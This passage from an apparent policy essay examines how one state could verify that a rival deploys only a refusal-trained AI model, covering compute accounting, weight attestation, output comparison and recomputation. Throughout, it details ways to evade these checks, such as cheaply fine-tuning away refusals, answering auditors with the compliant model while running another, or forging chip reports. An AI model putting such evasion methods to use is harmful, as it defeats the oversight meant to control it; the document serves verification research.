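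Some of the nuclear methods would still work reasonably well. B could look for a separate training run as inspectors look for an enrichment plant, by searching for a large building that uses a lot of power. Inspectors can count chips, which makes them the closest thing AI has to uranium. AI projects also employ people, who publish papers, change jobs and sometimes defect. Baker concludes from the nuclear record that, with enough preparation, states could manage the main difficulties of verifying rules on AI training. But this conclusion covers only training on very large numbers of specialised chips, so it does not apply to the stored copy.

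A rough calculation shows how much that omission could matter. As before, if a search that detects about 80 per cent of hidden models found nothing in A, B's estimate of the chance that A has a U would fall from 20 per cent to about 5. If 40 of 200 countries like A had a U, the search would miss 8 of the 40.

Suppose that 30 of the 40 made their U by copying a file, and only 10 trained it separately. The search still finds 8 of the 10 separate runs, but just 3 of the 30 copies. It misses 29 countries, so about 15 per cent of the 189 with a clean result have a U. These detection rates are guesses, and nobody has the experience to measure the real ones. But if copying is as easy to hide as it seems, B could run an inspection system as large as the IAEA's, and a clean result would lower its estimate of the chance that a country has a U only from 20 per cent to about 15.

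## Accounting for training compute: from Shavit's proposal to the 2025 and 2026 designs

B's inspectors can count the chips that trained a model. A large training run uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks, and only a few factories can make them. B could do compute accounting, which means asking A to explain what every chip has been doing and checking that the answers add up to all the work the chips could have done. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount of computing power, and its division between training and inference (running a finished model), among the things states can verify now or soon. Compute accounting covers everything A's known chips do, unlike tests of the restricted model R, so it has some chance of revealing an unrestricted variant U that A never mentioned.

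### Shavit's scheme, step by step

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out how accounting for training compute might work. (Chinchilla is a 2022 language model.) The scheme has a prover (here A), which must show that it is complying, and a verifier (here B), which checks. Shavit assumes that A will cheat if it gains by cheating and can keep looking innocent.

The accounting begins with the chip's firmware, its built-in control software, which briefly freezes the chip at random moments and copies whatever part of a model's weights is in memory. A stores the copy. The firmware also computes a fingerprint of the copy, which stays on the chip or goes to a server that B trusts. If A could predict when the copying would happen, it could swap in harmless weights just beforehand.

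B can learn very little from a fragment of a model alone, so A must also keep a record of each training run: the data in the order the model saw it, the settings, the random starting point and a series of checkpoints. Training is nearly deterministic, so in principle only the true record leads to that fragment. B tests the record by rerunning a few short stretches of the training. It starts from one checkpoint, feeds in the recorded data and checks whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. The two won't match exactly, because the hardware introduces small errors.

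A won't want B to see any of this material. Shavit proposes that A hand over only fingerprints at first. The real files later go into a small computer cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection, and B learns only whether the checks succeeded.

B also has to inspect some chips in person. With unlimited physical access, A could probably defeat a chip's security features and stop it logging, but most ways of doing so damage the chip visibly. Inspectors therefore pick chips at random, confirm the serial numbers, read the stored fingerprints and look for tampering. If A doesn't want foreign inspectors in its data centres, it can send the chosen chips to a neutral site.

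Finally, B needs a full list of A's chips to pick from. An international body would record each chip as it left the factory and update the entry whenever the chip changed hands. Fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make sufficiently advanced chips in 2023, so keeping such a list is more feasible than it sounds.

The weakest part is the training record, because A could forge it. For instance, A could claim that a suspicious fragment was the random starting point of a run that never progressed. Shavit would require every run to start from numbers that B could reproduce with a known generator. That would also stop A from presenting one long illegal run as several short legal ones. But researchers had already fooled the early methods for checking such records, and Shavit leaves finding a provably secure method as an open problem.

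### How many chips B has to inspect

B doesn't need to open every chip. It needs to find one that took part in the forbidden run and logged a fragment of it. For a run that fits inside one inspection period, the chance of this is

P = 1 − (1 − (k / C) × (1 − e^(−fT)))^s

where C is the number of chips A owns, k the number it used in the run, f the average number of snapshots per chip per day, T the length of the run in days and s the number of chips B inspects. The inner bracket is the chance that a chip in the run logged at least one snapshot.

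Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10^25 FLOP, or arithmetic operations. A owns 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and secretly trains a model with twice the permitted amount. Snapshots from the first half prove nothing, since A could have stopped at the limit. If the second half lasts 30 days, it occupies about 3,860 chips at full speed, or 3.9 per cent of the total. With one snapshot every ten days on average, 95 per cent of those chips will have logged something. A single random inspection then has a 3.7 per cent chance of catching A, and 62 inspections have a chance of

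1 − (1 − 0.0367)^62 ≈ 0.90

That is about 750 chips a year out of 100,000. A gains almost nothing by using fewer chips for longer, because B then has more months to find them. Spreading the run across several companies could help A more, so B should sample all of A's companies as a single pool.

Shavit also estimated that catching a training run of this size anywhere in the world would take about 232,000 inspections a year, assuming ten million chips, each three times as fast. That would require 232 inspectors if each handled 1,000 chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

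The chips have uses besides AI, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no simple way to detect whether a chip was being used for AI. Some chips would have to be exempt at first, and B's assurance would cover only the chips that A let it monitor. Companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features.

Shavit excludes small training jobs and the retraining of existing large models, and says that the owner of an existing model can copy its weights undetectably. The scheme is meant to catch the creation of a powerful model, but A has already created one legally.

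### The four checks in RAND's framework

By 2025 the problem had a tidier structure. Baker and colleagues, in their working paper for the American research organisation RAND, divide it into four things that B must verify:

- A's declared work happened as declared (subgoal 1.A).
- That work obeyed the rules (1.B).
- A's known data centres did no other large-scale work (2.A).
- A has no hidden data centres, or scattered chips that add up to one (2.B).

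A could train U undetected if any of these checks failed. It might give the training run a false label (a failure of 1.A), or describe the run honestly and hope that B doesn't notice what the data was for (1.B). It might also use undeclared machine time (2.A) or a secret site (2.B). A will choose the route least likely to expose it, so the whole system is about as good as its weakest check.

Compute accounting belongs to 2.A. In one version B counts the hours for which A's chips were active, using electricity meters on the servers, and works out how many hours the declared work should have taken:

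chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical top speed that it achieves in practice. If the explained hours come close to the metered ones, A had little time left for anything else. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the same goal in terms of chip-hours, where too few unverified ones must remain for a violation. It warns that this is hard to show with most methods of classifying what a chip is doing.

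Utilisation ranges from below 1 per cent to about 90 per cent, depending on the work and how well A's engineers have programmed it, and B can't measure it directly. Suppose A's 100,000 chips run for 90 days, or 216 million chip-hours, and A declares a training run that would fill all of them at 40 per cent utilisation. B's experts think that competent engineers should have reached 50 per cent, which Baker and colleagues call common for training. At that rate, the declared run would need only 173 million chip-hours. The other 43 million were either lost to A's inefficiency or used for a second run about a quarter the size of the first.

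B could offer to help A's engineers reach 50 per cent, so that A no longer has that excuse. Baker and colleagues suggest this, but note that it would mean giving technology to a rival. B could also compare each chip's detailed pattern of power use with the pattern the declared work should produce.

### A second training run and a retrained copy

The standard calculation, as *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives it for cloud companies reporting on their customers, multiplies peak speed, utilisation, active seconds and number of chips. For A's 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation:

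10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 × 100,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

Now suppose A takes R and trains it a little further to get rid of the refusals. Training takes roughly six operations for each active parameter (each weight the model uses at a given step) and each token, or fragment of a word. A model with 10^12 active parameters and a billion tokens of new text therefore needs

6 × 10^12 × 10^9 = 6 × 10^21 FLOP

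which is 0.002 per cent of what A's chips did in the 90 days. A billion tokens is also generous, since 1,000 examples can be enough for fine-tuning.

Even if B's accounting were excellent and explained 99 per cent of A's capacity, the missing 1 per cent could cover some 500 such jobs. That gap couldn't cover a second run the size of R's, which would need a hundred times as much capacity, or even a run one-tenth that size, which would need ten times as much.

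In practice 1 per cent looks optimistic. According to a figure that Baker and colleagues cite, the speed of the chips Meta used to train Llama 3 varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day. That daily variation represents as much compute as 500 to 1,000 retraining jobs, compared with about 13,000 for the disagreement over utilisation.

Inspecting chips at random does little better. At 40 per cent utilisation, 1,000 chips could do the retraining in about four hours. If each chip logs a snapshot every ten days, about 17 of them would log one in that time. B's 62 inspections had a 90 per cent chance of exposing the large run, but would have a 1 per cent chance of finding one of these 17 chips.

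B could ask for a stricter treaty. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which limit computation. The strictest, by Scher, bans training above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23, and begins regulating at 10^22. The retraining job falls below all three thresholds. But the proposal also regulates any group of machines more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which is more useful to B. A trillion-parameter model would barely fit on 16 H100s, let alone train on them, so A would need a larger cluster, either monitored or hidden.

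MIRI's *Mechanisms* favours another physical limit, on the connections between chips. Inspectors would let, say, 128 chips exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside. The slow connection would be enough for answering users' questions but not for joining a large training run. This limit wouldn't prevent the retraining, because 128 chips with enough memory could finish it by themselves in about 33 hours.

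The same difference in scale affects how many people know about the work. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors in the published credits for OpenAI's GPT-4, excluding Microsoft's staff, and 1,254 in those for Google's Gemini. Any contributor to a project that large might reveal it, whereas a retraining job might need only a handful of trusted engineers.

Even perfect accounting would miss a checkpoint that A saved before teaching R to refuse. A could open every data centre and declare every chip-hour truthfully and still keep the checkpoint, because the computation that produced it was part of R's own training run, which B has already inspected and approved.

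### Checking each job instead of the total

Some newer designs try to identify individual pieces of work. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a draft from MIRI, argues that measuring totals such as training compute is not enough to stop covert development. The proposed system is for rivals such as the United States and China, neither of which would trust a chip made by the other.

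It would work roughly as follows. Installers put a splitter, a simple piece of fused glass fibre, on the cables that carry data in and out of a group of A's machines. A small device computes fingerprints of everything that passes and sends only those to B, while A keeps the data. Weeks later, B picks some of the fingerprints at random, and A must produce the matching data in a sealed room inside its own facility or fail the check. The room contains at least three sets of computers, one trusted by A, one by B and one by a third party. Each set repeats the original computation, and no result leaves the room unless all the sets agree.

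Cankaya suggests that the treaty could also make A commit to every checkpoint, both during and after training. A would deposit fingerprints of the checkpoints, and of the data used between them, with an independent body, without revealing the files. If B later obtained a suspicious model, B could tell whether the model was one of these checkpoints, and A couldn't secretly change its record of how R was trained.

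This design does not necessarily miss small jobs. If each piece of work leaves its own evidence and a check always recognises forbidden work, 300 random checks have a 95 per cent chance of finding cheating that makes up 1 per cent of the work, and 3,000 checks have the same chance of finding 0.1 per cent. A retraining job that makes up 0.002 per cent would take about 150,000 checks, or fewer than 1,700 a day over 90 days. Cankaya expects automated systems to screen millions of jobs daily, so B could run enough checks, provided that the evidence was complete.

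That condition is hard to meet, because a job that runs entirely inside one group of machines might send nothing past the splitter. Cankaya proposes filling the machines' spare memory with random data and then demanding pieces of it at short notice. If A had used that memory for another model, it would have to fetch the data from elsewhere, which would take measurably longer. Nobody has yet shown that this works across the servers of a real AI cluster. Training also moves far more data between chips than inference does, so it is harder to monitor.

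The splitters could also help B by keeping future checkpoints from escaping. A trillion weights take up two terabytes, and a transfer that large would need an explanation. Cankaya thinks engineers could probably limit hidden channels, such as radio signals from the machines, to below a few kilobits a second. At one kilobit a second, smuggling out the whole file would take about 500 years. Guards would still have to stop people from carrying disks out.

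But A built R to use it, and each command post or aircraft that runs R needs a copy. B would have to monitor all those places as closely as the training site. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) argues that states could verify AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, but predicts severe political obstacles to detailed rules on mobile AI devices in weapons, which are the devices B worries about most. Nor would this monitoring cover machines that B doesn't know about. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which develops the same kind of traffic monitor, excludes hidden computing resources from its scope.

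An experiment from November 2026 takes a simpler approach to known machines. Earlier that year, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) had pointed out that power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from, for example, climate simulation, and that nobody had systematically tested the available classifiers against an operator trying to fool them. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of a graphics chip's electric current, using a coil that senses changes in the current. A program learned what the current looked like when the chip was idle or doing inference, then flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the stretches of recording in which the chip was training, including when Kimpson disguised the training in five different ways.

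This matters to B because the method identifies the kind of work being done, even when there is little of it. If A declared that certain machines only ran finished models, four hours of retraining on them might well set off an alarm.

A has some ways around the monitor. Kimpson found that if A trains in secret while the monitor is still learning what normal work looks like, it can miss later training entirely. A could also do the retraining on machines where it is allowed to train. Running a saved checkpoint is inference, so the monitor would most likely treat it as permitted work. To notice it, B would need to know which model was producing the outputs, which takes different tools that check the weights on a running machine.

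### Safeguards that are hard to remove

All these difficulties arise because anyone who holds a model's weights can undo its refusal training with little compute. If that changed, retraining R might take A enough compute to show up in B's accounts.

Researchers have been trying to build such safeguards, mainly to protect open-weight models from people who download them. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) reported a method that survived hundreds of steps of further training. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., 2024) then showed that such claims can depend heavily on how researchers set up their tests.

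Leaving dangerous knowledge out from the start has worked better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtering remained substantially effective through 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training on the missing material, more than ten times as long as protections added after training. It didn't reduce unrelated abilities, but the models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt.

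Filtering depends on sorting the text correctly, and some harmful material always gets through. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov and colleagues (2025) instead steered what a model learned about a chosen subject into a separate set of weights, then deleted those weights. When they removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, it took seven times as many steps to relearn the subject as a model treated with a standard method for removing knowledge after training. The models were small, and encyclopedia biology is very different from military hacking.

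Filtering the training data lasts longer than teaching a model to refuse, because retraining a filtered model means teaching it the missing subject. A model that refuses to explain how to shut down a power grid still contains that knowledge, so retraining only has to remove the refusal. A filtered model's earlier checkpoints don't contain the knowledge either, so filtering would also deal with the saved checkpoint, which compute accounting cannot find.

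Filtering is a poor fit for A's promise not to attack B, because the knowledge needed to attack B can't be separated from the knowledge needed to attack anyone else. A model that can break into power grids can break into B's. A would have to remove the skill altogether, giving up its use against anyone and probably much of its use in defending A's own grid. This is the guarantee about abilities that A seemed unlikely to offer in the first place. If A did offer it, B could test whether the skill was missing, but an officer might still be able to supply the missing facts in a prompt.

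These experiments also use very little compute by A's standards. Training on three hundred million tokens would take about 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP for a model with 10^12 active parameters, less than a third of the compute for the retraining job that already fell within B's margin of error. The safeguard would have to withstand retraining on about 500 billion tokens, some 1,700 times as many as in *Deep Ignorance*, before the compute used filled even a 1 per cent gap in the accounts. Nobody knows whether a much larger model would relearn faster or slower. A would also have all the filtered text, since it did the filtering.

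Baker and colleagues mention a different use for trained refusals. If AI systems come to do most of the engineering at AI companies, a treaty could require those systems to refuse to help with violations and to report them. People could remove this behaviour too, but then at least a few people would know about the violation and might report it.

### How long A would need to break out

A temporary safeguard can still be useful by lengthening A's breakout time, the delay before A has a working U. The table shows only the training time, assuming that A's chips run at 40 per cent utilisation and that splitting the work among them causes no losses. The third row is a hypothetical case in which A needs 100 billion tokens to restore knowledge that it had filtered out of R.

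| What A starts with | Extra training (FLOP) | Time on 1,000 chips | Time on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A saved checkpoint that never learned to refuse | None | None | None |
| R, with refusals added after pre-training | 6 × 10^21 | 4 hours | 3 minutes |
| R, with the knowledge filtered out | 6 × 10^23 | 17 days | 4 hours |
| Nothing usable | 3.1 × 10^26 | 25 years | 90 days |

The real times would be longer, because A must also prepare the data, test the result and connect it to its weapons. These steps are probably most of the delay in the first two rows. A hundredfold improvement in safeguards, from the second row to the third, delays A by more than two weeks if it has to work on a small hidden cluster, but by only a few hours if it uses everything it has. But B might notice 100,000 chips all stopping their normal work at once.

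B also has to find out in time to respond. Shavit's calculation is for catching a run within 30 days after it ends, when U would already exist. To catch A halfway through a run, B can set its threshold at a fraction of the forbidden size and inspect chips continuously. That could give B a month or two of warning during a 90-day run, enough to protest, prepare its defences or restart its own programme. Monthly inspections give no warning of retraining that takes four hours.

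Even the 90 days will shrink as chips get faster and training methods need less computation each year to produce the same ability. Baker and colleagues think this approach probably isn't a viable way to hold back any particular ability indefinitely. They see verification as a way to watch the frontier while others prepare for what follows.

How much compute accounting can lower B's estimate depends mainly on which route A would have to take. In the earlier example of 200 countries, 30 had made a U by copying and 10 by separate training. If compute accounting catches 95 per cent of the separate runs and 1 per cent of the copies, both guesses, a clean result lowers B's estimate only from 20 per cent to about 16.

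Now suppose better safeguards, and monitoring of the weights from the first day of training, had forced 30 of the 40 to train U separately and left only ten able to copy. The same accounting would miss about 11 countries, and a clean result would lower B's estimate to about 7 per cent.

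## Attesting which weights are running: experiments and hardware designs

B needs weight attestation to catch A running a saved checkpoint. Weight attestation is evidence that a particular set of weights, and no other, is running on a particular machine. If B had this evidence for every machine A could use in an attack, it would establish claim 2, that A uses the restricted model R wherever force could be used. It wouldn't reveal an unrestricted variant U stored on a disk in a safe, but it might leave A very few places to run one.

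### From a hash to a checked report

The evidence starts with a hash, a digital fingerprint of R's file that A would include in its declaration. If the hash function is sound, nobody can recover the file from the hash or make a second file with the same hash. A can therefore disclose R's hash without revealing the weights, and can't later pass off a different file as R.

The rest of the chain has four steps:

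1. B's engineers hash the file they test and keep the result.
2. B sends one of A's machines a fresh random number, so that A can't reuse an old report.
3. The machine hashes the weights it has loaded and returns that hash together with B's number.
4. B compares the two hashes.

MIRI's *Summary* of its work on verification recommends a similar check that the model a state submits for testing is the one it deploys, to catch a state that submits a weaker model. State A would instead be tempted to submit a more restrained model, and the same check would catch that.

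The third step is the weak one because A owns the machine. A's engineers could program it to send R's hash while it runs U. B needs some reason to believe the report, or a way to do without it.

### Prompts, add-ons and tools

Even a truthful report of R's hash wouldn't show how R will behave, because A can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. A could use a system prompt, the standing instructions an operator puts before every conversation, to tell R that B has surrendered and that B's power grid now belongs to A. A could undo the refusal training with an add-on, a small extra set of weights that the software combines with the original ones, which could take up less than 1 per cent as much space as the model. A could also set the software that picks R's words to discard any answer that begins with a refusal and try again.

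Tool use is an even harder problem, because an AI agent does much of its work by calling other programs, and one of those could be U on a different machine. R would handle the ordinary parts of an officer's order, the software would pass the rest to U, and every report from R's machine would still be true.

A would have to commit to hashes of the weights, the add-ons, the system prompt, the tools and the software connecting them. Officers would want to change prompts often, so B would have to either approve each new prompt or satisfy itself that R refuses under any prompt. Compressing the weights to save memory also changes the hash, so A would need to declare each compressed copy. B should test those copies separately, since Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, warn that compression might inadvertently affect a model's safety.

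### Signed reports from secure chips

Some chips can produce a report of what they have loaded that their owner supposedly can't alter. They contain a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off area that shields code and data even from the machine's owner. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that modern processors have these areas and that AI chips such as NVIDIA's H100 increasingly do too. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key. The chip hashes what it has loaded, combines the hash with B's random number and signs the result with the key. B then checks the signature against the manufacturer's records.

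The secure mode slows a model only slightly when it handles many requests at once. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on one H100 with 64 simultaneous requests. It produced 943 tokens a second with the secure mode on and 971 with it off, a loss of less than 3 per cent. With one request at a time, the loss was about 15 per cent.

Size is more of a problem, because a model with a trillion weights needs at least 16 chips. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, current AI chips don't yet support this mode for work that spans several chips, although NVIDIA has suggested that its next generation will. Baker and colleagues propose that a whole cluster issue certificates stating whether it is training or running a model, and which parts of its memory hold the weights. They also warn that A could build a cluster from a mixture of compliant and malicious chips.

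As Cai and colleagues point out, secure chips move the customer's trust from the company that runs the model to the company that made the chip. That helps someone renting a model from an unknown firm, but it may not help B at all. If A is the United States, the chip manufacturer is probably an American company, which A's government can pressure.

B also has to consider that A, as a state, has unusual resources for attacking its own chips. Secure chips work best against hackers who reach a machine over a network, or against a cloud company's own staff. A state can take its chips to a laboratory and spend months measuring their power use and timing for traces of the secret key that signs their reports. Once A has the key, it can sign any report it likes. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) cites researchers who have already broken the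 H100's protections at low cost, and notes that NVIDIA excludes advanced physical attacks from what the design is meant to resist. MIRI also doubts that existing chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state. Regular inspections for tampering would help, but B had hoped that signed reports would reduce the need for inspectors.

### Comparing answers from two sources

B could compare the deployed model's answers with those of R instead of relying on the machine's report. B would need a way to send questions to the deployed model and a genuine copy of R.

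Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test for customers who pay for one model and suspect that they are getting another. The customer puts the same prompts to both sources many times and counts how many positions in each pair of answers contain the same token. Two sources that run the same model should agree with each other about as often as each agrees with itself:

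distance = (average matches within source 1) + (average matches within source 2) − 2 × (average matches between them)

Suppose that two answers from R match in 12 of 50 positions on average, as do two answers from the deployed model, but an answer from R and one from the deployed model match in only 8. The distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 8 = 8, whereas for identical models it would be close to zero. The customer then works out how often chance alone would produce a distance that large.

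Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a snippet from Wikipedia, and set the false alarm rate at 5 per cent. With ten answers per prompt, the test had a median 77.4 per cent chance of detecting that someone had compressed or watermarked the model. When they fine-tuned a Llama model on 1,000 examples, the test usually detected the change after a single pass through the examples, even when these were code, which has little to do with Wikipedia. This is encouraging for B because it suggests that retraining R to remove its refusals would leave traces in its answers about harmless subjects.

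The test also worked on real companies. Of 31 commercial services offering Llama models in the summer of 2024, 11 gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies that passed. The researchers didn't share the results with it before publication.)

These companies were probably cutting costs, and nothing suggests they were trying to fool this test. Cai and colleagues did try to fool it, by mixing the genuine model's answers with those of a compressed copy. When 20 per cent came from the copy, the test did no better than chance. A provider could also recognise an auditor's questions and send only those to the genuine model. A could do the same by answering B's questions with R and its officers' orders with U, much as Volkswagen's cars turned on their emissions controls for laboratory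 tests. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the test to unofficial resellers of AI models, warns that the test covers only the answers examined and doesn't certify that the service is honest.

An audit can also mistake a change in settings for a change of model. The audit in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) flagged a swapped model 78 per cent of the time and a small change in temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are, only 8 per cent of the time. But it also flagged 61 per cent of cases in which the same model had merely done more or less reasoning. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest providers choose their own temperature, system prompts and software, usually without documenting them, so a comparison with one standard set-up can wrongly suggest a substitution. Unless A had committed to its settings in advance, it could blame almost any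 mismatch on them.

### Recomputing sampled outputs

If A logs prompts, answers and settings, and commits to the log with hashes, B can check more exactly by having random entries recomputed with R's weights, as in the sealed room described earlier. R and U may give similar answers to a question about the weather. But if an officer ordered an attack on B and U helped plan it, the log would contain the plan, and rerunning R on the same order would produce a refusal.

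This is harder than it sounds because computers round the result of every addition, so the order of the additions matters. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant figures. It would calculate (1,000 + 4) + 4 as 1,000, because each 4 is rounded away, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) as 1,010. AI chips add billions of numbers in an order that depends on the hardware, the software and how many requests they are handling. Occasionally a rounding difference changes a word in the model's answer, and everything after it changes as well. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites an experiment in which one model received the same prompt 1,000 times, with deliberate randomness turned off, and gave 80 different answers.

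Their own method allows for these differences. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and common software adds random noise to the scores and picks the highest total. The noise comes from a number called a seed. If A reveals the seed, B can generate exactly the same noise and calculate which token the model should have chosen. B then measures the gap:

gap = (score + temperature × noise for B's token) − (score + temperature × noise for A's token)

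If A and B arrive at the same token, the gap is zero. If B's token has a total of 8.31 and A's has 8.29, rounding could explain the difference, but if A's has 3.10, the difference has another cause.

Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three open-weight models with up to 30 billion parameters, using 2,000 prompts and about a million tokens for each set-up. On honest machines, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. The method detected heavily compressed weights within 300 tokens, or roughly 200 words, scoring above 0.999 on a scale where 1 means perfect detection with very few false alarms. It was less effective when B had to accept several types of chip as honest, and couldn't then reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 in the largest model. A therefore has more room to make small changes when B accepts a wider range of equipment.

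A related method, which compares condensed records of the model's internal calculations, needed only two tokens to detect the compression. But it shows only that the calculations match the text. An operator could write any text, then run it through the right model to produce a matching record.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that most of the apparent randomness disappears if A records the type of chip, the exact weights, how the work is split among chips, the software versions and the batch size (the number of requests processed together). With these fixed, repeated runs matched to the last bit, except for certain compressed models whose software adds numbers in an unpredictable order. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of four types of NVIDIA chip on an ordinary processor. In one test, it predicted 71 million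 intermediate values from a small model without an error. B could therefore check A's work on B's own computers, without buying the same chips or trusting their manufacturer.

If A slips unreported requests into a batch, the rounding can reveal them, since the sums for the reported requests may change slightly. This check isn't reliable, because neighbouring batch sizes sometimes gave identical results, and batch size often made no difference when the model was reading a long text.

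The hardware requirements look manageable. Cankaya's figures imply that about 30 server processors could recheck 3,200 answers a day for a model with 100 billion active parameters, or perhaps 300 processors for a model of R's size. A sample of 3,200 is enough to catch an operator who misreports 0.1 per cent of the answers. This work covers only inference. Checking the training records that Shavit's scheme relies on is harder, because training software uses the unpredictable kind of addition more often.

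All these methods require R's weights on the machine that does the checking, and A won't want to give those to B. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this problem, because it proves mathematically that a calculation is correct without revealing anything else about it. But at the speeds Karvonen and colleagues cite for a model with 13 billion parameters, one stage of the proof would take about 23 days for an answer of 2,000 tokens, and another would take about 18 days.

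### Checking what fills a chip's memory

A log covers only the work that A chose to record, so a machine might also be running U without logging it. B could fill the machine's spare memory with random data, as Cankaya's monitoring system would, to leave no room for U. An 80-gigabyte chip holding a sixteenth of R's trillion weights, at one byte each, has only about 17 gigabytes to fill.

Monfared and colleagues built a timed check of this kind that doesn't rely on the chip's own security features. At an unpredictable moment, the verifier sends a puzzle that the chip can solve only by reading many scattered pieces of the random data, so the answer arrives late if A has moved the data elsewhere.

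B could use R's weights in the same way, by basing the puzzle on a random selection of them. A machine running U would have to load R before it could answer, and moving 63 gigabytes into each chip takes about a second even over a fast connection. A small add-on is harder to exclude, because one that is 1 per cent of the size of R takes up only about 0.6 gigabytes per chip. To rule it out, B would have to account for almost all of the memory.

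Monfared and colleagues describe their measurements as heuristic indicators, not proofs. They tested individual chips, but B would have to time thousands of them in a busy data centre without mistaking ordinary delays for cheating.

### The Oxford design: commitments and a neutral data centre

B wants to examine R's weights with secret questions, and A wants to keep the weights secret. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report that Ben Harack led at the University of Oxford, proposes examining them in a data centre that the two states build, inspect and guard together, where neither could see the other's data.

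Suppose B wants to check what one of A's clusters was doing last Tuesday. Verification hardware at the cluster has already hashed everything involved, including the weights and the code, and B has received the hashes. A sends the original files, encrypted, to the neutral data centre, where machines confirm that the files match the hashes. B sends its tests, also encrypted. The machines run the tests on those weights and release only the results.

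This would fix a weakness in the original tests of R. Engineers from B could run ten thousand simulated crises on the model that A actually deployed, and A couldn't train R on those crises because it would never see them.

The design can produce the hashes at A's cluster in two ways. One uses the secure modes of existing AI chips, which could quickly cover an important share of A's computing but has the weaknesses already described. The other puts new devices in the network connections, similar to the one that *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* sketches, and encloses the machines so that no data can bypass the devices. These devices don't need the most advanced manufacturing, so the two states could produce them together. Harack and colleagues think a focused effort might have them ready in as little as several months, though they say much is unknown about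 the cost and difficulty of installing them at scale. If both methods were used, A would have to defeat two sets of equipment that B trusts for different reasons.

The Oxford team deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, including that armed forces will use AI for secret work and that treaties may need to regulate even that. They suggest research on sealed containers of computers that inspectors could monitor after an army had moved them to a secret location. This monitoring might cover some of the places that worry B most. They largely leave it to intelligence agencies to find sites that A hasn't declared.

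### Neutrons from the SS-20 and SS-25

Arms inspectors have had to tell a forbidden object from a permitted one before. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the longer-range SS-25. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes the two as identical from the outside, but the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one. Inspectors measured the neutrons coming from the warheads and could tell which missile it was without taking it apart.

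Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, argue that AI has no equivalent of a neutron count, which trained experts can independently check against an objective standard. No comparable measurement shows in advance that an AI system will cause harm, and methods for reading a model's weights aren't yet good enough to convince experts everywhere.

A hash is more precise than a neutron count, since it distinguishes R from a copy with one altered weight. But B has to rely on A's computer to produce the hash, whereas the inspectors brought their own detector, and a warhead emits neutrons whether or not its owner cooperates. The neutron reading also showed whether a missile was a forbidden one, while a hash shows only whether a file is R. A file with an unfamiliar hash could be U or something unrelated, such as air force payroll records. B also can't tell R and U apart from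 outside the building, because they are the same size and run on the same chips at about the same power.

The neutron detector couldn't find an SS-20 hidden in a forest either, because it could only identify the missile in front of the inspectors. But a hidden missile force needs launchers, crews and bases, which satellites have some chance of detecting. How much A would need in order to use U depends on what A wants to do with it.

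### How many chips an unrestricted variant needs

Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, or 2 × 10^12 FLOP for a model with a trillion active parameters. Suppose A wants 100,000 agents running U, each producing 50 tokens a second, on chips that manage 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice. It needs

100,000 × 50 × 2 × 10^12 / (4 × 10^14) = 25,000 chips

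For 100 agents, the same formula gives 25 chips. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the large force would draw 35 megawatts and need a substantial data centre. The 100-agent force would draw 35 kilowatts, about as much as 30 American homes, and fit in a few cabinets.

Attestation could therefore make mass use of U difficult. If A owns 100,000 chips and B can attest the weights on all but a few, the remaining chips limit how many agents A can run in secret.

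| Share of A's chips that B can't attest | Chips | Agents running U |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25,000 | 100,000 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 400 |
| 0.025% | 25 | 100 |

Chips often generate text less efficiently than this. At a tenth of the assumed speed, 100,000 agents would need 250,000 chips, more than A has, while 100 agents would need 250. But if better methods cut the computation per token to a tenth, 25 chips could run 1,000 agents at the assumed speed.

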